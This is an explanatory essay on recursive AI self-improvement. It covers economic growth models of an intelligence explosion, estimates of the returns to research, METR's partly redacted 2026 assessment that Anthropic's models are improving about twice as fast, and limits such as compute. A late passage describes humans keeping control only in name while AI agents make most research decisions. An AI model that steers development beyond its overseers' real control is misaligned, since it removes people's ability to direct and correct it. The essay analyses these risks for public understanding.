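Their central disagreement is still open because it concerns what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, which nobody has demonstrated. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the problem in terms of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called this an open problem. Later models are attempts to quantify those returns.

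### The growth model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. It doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips, or finds some other improvement that is equally useful. Let *R* be research effort. A standard way for economists to describe innovation is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The constant *c* only sets the pace. λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The real value is probably lower, since researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work and some jobs have to wait for others. β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software becomes twice as efficient.

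While people do all the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of artificial researchers that the chips can run, so *R* is proportional to *A*, and *A* can take its place in the formula:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ · *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) Better software now supplies more researchers, but it also leaves them with harder problems. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and slows down if λ is smaller than β.

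The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, or *r*, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If research effort grows steadily, software eventually grows steadily too, *r* times as fast as effort, because at that rate the added effort exactly offsets ideas getting harder to find. So *r* is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and researchers can estimate it from the past, when people did all the work.

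### A worked example

Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.7 (*r* ≈ 1.43) | β = 1 (*r* = 1) | β = 1.3 (*r* ≈ 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes | 0.81 times as long as the last | As long as the last | 1.23 times as long as the last |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
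| Second doubling | 4.9 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.6 months | 6 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| First ten together | 28 months | 60 months | 182 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes a little over two years if β is 0.7, and about fifteen years if β is 1.3. Progress never stops in the slower case, so an *r* below 1 still allows very large gains over a much longer time.

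When β is 0.7, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 32 months (6 + 4.9 + 4 + …). In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined a similar series, in which AIs take two years to double the speed of their own computers, then one year, then six months, so that their speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers traces the same idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

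No real process can do this. If β stayed at 0.7, the hundredth doubling would take about a fiftieth of a second, too little time to test an idea, let alone train a model. There must also be some limit to what software can do with a given chip. No program, however clever, will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. As software gets near that limit, improvements become scarce, β rises and *r* falls below 1. A graph of progress then looks like a stretched S, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

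The human population has followed the first part of such a curve. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more food and more ideas about farming, which supported still more people. Extending this trend would have predicted an infinite population before long, but growth has slowed a great deal since the 1960s.

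The ceiling rules out infinite progress, but progress could still be explosive before reaching it. Whether it is depends on how far away the ceiling is and whether *r* is above 1 when AI takes over the research.

### Estimating *r* for AI software

Tom Davidson and William MacAskill work at Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that has published some of the best-known estimates. Davidson and Daniel Eth put *r* for AI software between 0.5 and 2. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) later gave a middle estimate of 1.2.

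Davidson and Houlden started with a measurement by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training image-recognition software doubled about 1.4 times. They doubled this figure to 2.8, because more efficient training lets developers make an AI that is more capable as well as cheaper. They raised it to 4 to allow for improvements developers make after pretraining. Then they reduced it to 3, because a fixed stock of chips would limit new experiments, and to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which to find easy new improvements. Finally, they reduced it to 1.2, because discoveries tend to get harder over time.

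This estimate rests on one measurement, from a rather different kind of AI, and five adjustments that are partly guesswork. Any one of the last three adjustments could have pushed the result below 1 if it had been a bit larger. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Measurements of other software don't narrow the range much. Davidson and colleagues list Epoch's estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to allocate resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Critics have lower estimates, and some think a shortage of computing power would stop the loop much sooner.

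### How much progress could fit into a year?

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up after AI takes over the research, but not how fast progress is at the start. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The AIs would do 900 times as much thinking, but research wouldn't be 900 times as fast, because they would get in each other's way and have to share the same chips for their experiments.

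Davidson and Houlden represent the need for chips with another number, α (alpha), which measures how much progress depends on thinking rather than experiments. In their version *r* is λα/β, and the simple model above is the case where α is 1. With their middle values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, 900 times as much thinking speeds up software research about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Less advanced AI might already have made some of the easy gains by then, so Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious middle estimate of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

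They assume that software has recently doubled in efficiency every three months. An eightfold speed-up would cut this to about eleven days. After that, acceleration would make little difference at first. With their middle values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first. If *r* were 0.9 instead of 1.2, it would take about 2% more. These differences accumulate, but the initial speed-up matters more than whether *r* is above or below 1, at least when *r* is close to 1. A company in this position would see extraordinary progress in the first few months whether or not it was technically in an explosion.

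Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different combinations of these values. They also assumed that software efficiency has a ceiling between a million and ten million billion times the level of the first fully automated researchers' software, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as efficiency rises to that ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, progress stops accelerating after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, though it stays fast for much longer.

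In about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happened in under a year, and in about 40% it happened in four months or less. In about 20%, more than ten years of progress happened within one year. They didn't think thirty years of progress in one year was possible without a radically new approach to AI. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, but the simulated progress would start from AI that can already do the work of a company's whole research staff.

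These results leave out any growth in the number of chips, which would speed up progress. They also leave out any pause for people to understand what the AI has built or check that it is safe. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. It is still useful because, on its assumptions, both a complete transformation over a weekend and a return to the old pace look very unlikely once the first automated researchers arrive.

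### Wider loops through chips

A company that runs out of software improvements could still get more intelligence from better chips, or from more of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and better ways to use existing chips. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research that companies such as Nvidia do now. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the factories, the chips and more robots.

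They estimate *r* for each loop, and a rough chance that the loop would keep progress accelerating if people did nothing to slow it.

| Loop | Estimate of *r* | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip design | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Clearly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

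For chip design, past data suggest that computing power per dollar doubled about five times each time total research inputs doubled. Davidson and colleagues reduce this to 3, because people's thinking is only part of those inputs, and then double it to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. They then lower it to about 4 because ideas are getting harder to find, and lower it further because some experts believe that present chip technology is close to its physical limits. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes *r* equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises it. A shortage of raw materials could lower it.

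When the loops run together, their values of *r* add up. Suppose *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip design, so neither loop could accelerate by itself. If AI systems' research effort doubles, software improves by 0.7 doublings and chips by 0.6. Both improvements increase the research effort available for the next round, which therefore grows by 1.3 doublings. That is more than the initial one doubling, so the combined process accelerates.

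Davidson and colleagues call their paper a rough research note, and their percentages are judgments, not measurements. The loops may also fail together, since all three would be weaker if, for example, extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. The loop most likely to accelerate is probably the slowest to start. A company can install better software on its existing chips in an afternoon, but a chip factory takes years to build, and nobody yet has robots that can build one unaided.

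The difference between these loops also matters to Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. Chipmaking relies on suppliers around the world, so an explosion that depended on it would probably be gradual and spread out, as Hanson expected. A software explosion could happen inside one company, using chips it already has. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, a six-month lead amounts to two doublings. At one every eleven days, a company that automated its research six months before its rivals would complete about 16 doublings in that time, while they completed two. Its lead would be smaller if rivals copied its ideas, as they often do, but they would first have to notice and understand them.

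## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Nobody has automated a whole research staff, but AI already helps the people who build it, and METR has tried to measure how much. Its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is probably the best public evidence, but it is frustrating to read because METR couldn't publish most of the evidence that persuaded it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included around fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from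 AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further speed-up.

Anthropic let the team see test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and its spending on AI agents. It also shared data on which employees deserved credit for which advances, according to the list Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on records and on what people told it.

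METR then gave Anthropic a draft of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed whatever it didn't want to make public. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement published by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That may well be true, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

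METR has some independence, since it is funded by donations and controlled its own conclusions. But it needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

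### What the test scores show

Most of the published case that AI is speeding up AI research relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result depends heavily on three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. They make a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely, whereas the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the old pace. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

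The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the possible error in each model's score. An index like AECI has no natural unit. If a new model solves tasks that the last one couldn't, the size of its improvement depends on how much harder those tasks were, which researchers have to assume. METR tried several assumptions and got estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

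Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. METR suggested that AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

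All of this concerns what METR calls "well-specified tasks", such as fixing a bug, where someone can state clearly what counts as success. Deciding which research programme to pursue for the next six months is not well specified. Developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can check, so the index may exaggerate how much the models are improving at other tasks.

The tests are also becoming less informative, because a better model can barely improve on a nearly perfect score. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching that point, and METR has the same problem with publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

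METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Not everyone on the team agreed, and those who did relied partly on redacted evidence. The published scores make some acceleration likely, but readers have to trust METR's judgement to accept the twofold estimate.

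### Is AI the cause?

A sudden increase in the computing power Anthropic uses would have been the most mundane explanation for the faster progress. METR confidently ruled out one version of this explanation, finding that the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models has been growing, but that this growth hasn't sped up enough to account for the faster progress.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed to the acceleration. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 but don't explain why the faster pace has lasted. METR estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which doesn't mean that AI did 80% of the research. METR called that number very uncertain, Anthropic's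 own staff had no agreed figure, and most of the reasoning behind the estimate is secret.

Judging by the interviews, AI may be helping by letting researchers test more ideas. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that programming an idea could take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments. With AI to write the code, they run many more. Most of the ideas presumably still fail, but a team that can test twenty in a week is more likely to find one that works.

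Staff also answered informal polls on Slack, the workplace chat service, by adding emoji to a message. In October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering and may be bad at judging productivity gains.

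METR had criticized Anthropic's staff surveys before. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report as part of its evidence that its models were not close to automating research. When METR (2026) reviewed that report in May, it objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that wasn't in the report.

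Code is easier to count than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving only his own opinion, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is a big assumption now that AI can produce code so easily. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

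### Why doubling the pace is such a large effect

If AI doubled the output of every researcher at Anthropic, the company's models would improve much less than twice as fast, because progress also depends on things other than researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a doubled pace of progress to how much help researchers must be getting from AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

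Her calculation starts from the fact that models get better both because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose that before the speed-up each contributed one unit of progress a year, so the total was two. To reach four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. The software side of research must therefore go three times as fast, not twice. (Cotra's own range is about two to three, since she isn't sure how much of the acceleration AI caused.)

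Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and experiments matter equally, so that:

software progress ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If thinking and experiments have equal weight in software progress, and computing power stays on its old path, tripling that progress takes nine times as much work from researchers. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, in their model of a software explosion, also gives the two equal weight.

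| Researchers work | Software research goes | Models improve overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Doubling everyone's output speeds up progress by only about a fifth. That is within the range that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had predicted for AI this year, which Mowshowitz gives as a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

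Cotra then raises the requirement, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire fast enough to make up for that, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace at double. She thinks that after several months of this, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast. By this she means that each of them would seem to live through ten working days for every day that passes outside, not that each would have the output of a ten-person team, since ten people get in each other's way.

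Her estimate is close to the 12 that staff gave in the Slack polls. The agreement is suggestive, but the polls are weak evidence and her estimate is the product of several guesses. If the true acceleration is 1.4 rather than 2, the first two steps of her calculation give a little over three times, before allowing for harder ideas.

### Did the extra computing power do some of it?

Her calculation assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its earlier rate. METR said only that faster growth in *training* compute wasn't the cause. Companies also use chips to test ideas and to run the AI agents that help with research, and spending on those uses could have grown faster than before.

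Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic's research compute probably grew faster too. If AI lets researchers devise and program more experiments, a sensible company will buy more chips to run them. He borrows a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to researchers' work to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much work if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times as much if research compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then be under half, compared with METR's 80%.

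This is a good objection, but he infers the growth in research compute from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the figures that could confirm it are not public. There's also no single correct way to divide the credit. In Greenblatt's model, software research becomes 1.83 times as fast if only the researchers' work triples, 1.64 times as fast if only the chips triple, and three times as fast if both do. The separate gains of 0.83 and 0.64 add up to 1.47, while the combined gain is 2, so about a quarter of the combined gain exists only because both tripled. Tadepalli can fairly assign some of that to the chips, but METR could just as fairly say that Anthropic would have had much less use for the chips without AI.

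Dean Ball makes a similar complaint in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argues that Anthropic's agents write software, design experiments and produce training data using computing power that every leading company has expanded enormously since METR's baseline period. The role of computing power affects what happens next, because a company can copy a better model at once but has to buy more chips and wait for them. If the speed-up depends heavily on new chips, better software alone won't keep it growing.

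### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a particular reason to care whether the figure reaches two, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. By then the company intends to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

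In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

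METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as METR's main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic itself had changed its position by then. A few days before METR's assessment, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in share offering documents, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks, but the statement is still striking.

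Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She may be right, but METR's finding doesn't quite establish it. METR compared the past year with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI made much difference. If Anthropic once sustained a faster pace than its average for those nineteen months, it could now be moving at twice that average and still be below the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

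### What the companies count

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude was leading, and the figure measures the share of work Claude led, not the importance of that work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, projected from this trend that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the easiest work to hand over usually goes first, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer to hand over than the first.

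The 26% is compatible with METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. An agent can lead the clean-up of a dataset from start to finish without being able to design a better model. But METR's interviewees described "signs of life" in more autonomous research and expected it to play a larger part soon.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

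In November, OpenAI reported a small change in its overall rate of progress, which is harder to reconcile with METR's result. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, and if heavy use were enough to double the pace at Anthropic, one might expect something similar at OpenAI. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, or its internal models were further ahead. Or perhaps the jump at Anthropic is due more to the choice of starting date and how AECI works than METR believes. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data supports the more sceptical interpretation.

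Google's public statements are less useful here. Alphabet, its parent company, said in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code, but neither that figure nor Sergey Brin's "treadmill" remark measures how fast research is going. Even if AI writes half of a company's code, its researchers could spend the time they save waiting for experiments to finish.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

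In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the questions behind two papers that researchers had written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The original researchers judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

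Two projects is a very small sample. The people who evaluated them had already answered the same questions in their own way, which might have made them stricter. Both companies have also released better models since. Still, the result fits what people inside the companies describe. The agents could build and run things, but they couldn't turn that into research an expert in the field would accept.

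### Weak recursion, or the start of something stronger?

Ball thinks METR found undeniably good evidence of weak recursion, which people direct, and almost no evidence of strong recursion. His argument depends on the phrase "well-specified tasks". Someone has to specify them, he writes, and he suspects it is usually a human researcher following goals that managers and executives have set. Ball works for OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, but says the views are his own.

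His conclusion is probably right, but that isn't a good argument for it. The "well-specified tasks" in METR's finding are those on which Anthropic's models are improving, such as benchmark problems, not the jobs the models do for Anthropic's researchers. Even if a model had designed its successor entirely by itself, people would still test the successor on well-specified tasks, and METR could have described the result in the same words.

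The better evidence for Ball's view comes from METR, which learned from staff that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by making its own discoveries. The rejected projects in Kirgis and colleagues' test also support it, as does the fact that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of their central ideas.

People who think strong recursion is near mostly accept this description of the present but expect it to be outdated very soon. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra expects the speed-up to compound, and her version of the extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after the assessment.

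METR gave them some support. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. But it had changed its mind several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted that part of the analysis, so others can't check whether METR missed something.

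Progress could also keep accelerating without strong recursion. Cotra calculates that if researchers went from working ten times as fast to forty times as fast, software research would become about twice as fast again, even if people still chose every goal. Ball agrees that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anyone has yet seen and make the most capable systems considerably more dangerous. He doesn't think this justifies a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because the companies rely on AI for safety research too.

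He does want people to stay in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". As research speeds up, it will get harder to tell whether they are in control in fact or only in name. A researcher who approves forty plans in an afternoon, because the agents produce them that fast, has the same job title and appears in the same records as one who directs the work by studying each plan for a day before approving it. But in the first case, the agents are making most of the decisions.

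## What could keep the loop from running away?

METR found nothing that looked likely to slow Anthropic's research much over the next twelve months, but people who doubt that AI progress will run away can point to several obstacles. Some would weaken the feedback between better AI and faster research, while others would only delay its effects on everyone outside the AI companies.

### Ideas get harder to find

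A main reason the philosopher David Thorstad doubts an intelligence explosion is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip roughly every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and drug development. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception, and an explosion would need progress to keep accelerating for a long time.

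Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced modest gains. As computers became exponentially faster, the ratings of chess programs rose in roughly a straight line. This is weaker evidence because every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a straight-line rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds.

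The figures for chips don't show that a loop would gradually slow down, either. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Output therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of effort, so *r*, the returns to research, was far above 1. Ideas got harder to find, but so slowly that progress would have sped up if better chips had been able to replace the engineers who designed them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI software could replace the researchers who develop it.

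The most recent estimates of *r* for AI are a little above 1 but very uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. (Hinton, Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI are among the co-authors.) If *r* stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months.

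But the 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of them rules out a slowdown. The estimates also come from years in which companies were adding chips very quickly, and some of the progress that looks like better software may have depended on the extra chips, which would make the true *r* lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, which would make it higher.

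All of this assumes that AI has already taken over the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI is useful enough today to keep its own progress accelerating with no more people or chips. Their answer depends on three quantities:

1. *Returns to research.* Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the companies' staff and chips, so *r* comes out at about 1.
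2. *Capability gained from efficiency.* Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index.
3. *Research effort gained from capability.* Nobody has measured this, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be.

With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 index points, that doubling is about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

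The gain so far seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies couldn't yet show that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is still too high. At 9% per point, doubling the software's efficiency raises research effort by only about half. They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

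Their paper also lists other estimates of the same inputs, and using them changes the answer a great deal. In the table, a loop with a strength of 1 only just sustains itself.

| Figures used | Research effort added per point | Effort needed per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central figures of Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| The same, but AI makes researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as technical workers told METR | 2–4% | 15% | 0.14–0.28 |
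| The central figures, but software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates | 9% | 7% | 1.2 |

So the published evidence is compatible with a loop that is far too weak to run away and with one that is already strong enough. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, which is one of the main disclosures Cunningham and colleagues ask for.

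According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. This is what we would expect if ideas are still getting harder to find and the company is paying more to find them. AI could still have played a large role, because the spending includes chips to run AI agents, and their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

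### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

Suppose a company suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers, all of them AIs, but no more chips to test their ideas on. How much faster its research goes depends on whether thinking and computing power are substitutes or complements.

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with one oven gains something from a second baker but almost nothing from a tenth. In AI research, extra thinking could substitute for computing power if researchers used it to design better experiments and skip the pointless ones. The two are complements if every promising idea still needs a test that uses a lot of computing power.

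Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If *L* is the amount of thinking, *K* is computing power for research, and both start with equal weight, then:

research effort = (½·*K*^ρ + ½·*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows how much research effort grows when thinking increases and the number of chips stays the same.

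| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | About 3,200 times |

If σ is 0.5, extra thinking can at most double research effort. Both Cotra's calculation about Anthropic and the simulations by Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of 1, a convenient middle value.

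Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries in those years. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards chips, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

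Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, which counts how many near-full-size experiments a company can afford instead of its raw computing power, because the experiments that matter may have to be nearly as big as the models they are meant to improve. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as computing power became cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with thinking. This version's estimate of how easily thinking can replace experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking alone achieves almost nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly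 implausible.

Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to guess some salaries from job adverts and similar sources. They also assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that computing power for research was always a third of computing power for training. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same, but if it changed much, either estimate could be badly wrong.

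More data of this kind may not help as much as knowing how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some things from very small models, such as how prediction errors fall as training grows, and better methods might let them extrapolate more. But some improvements make a big difference only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, has a big advantage over older designs in large training runs but a fairly small one in small runs. If most future improvements are like that, a company with a fixed stock of chips could discover good new methods but be unable to benefit from them.

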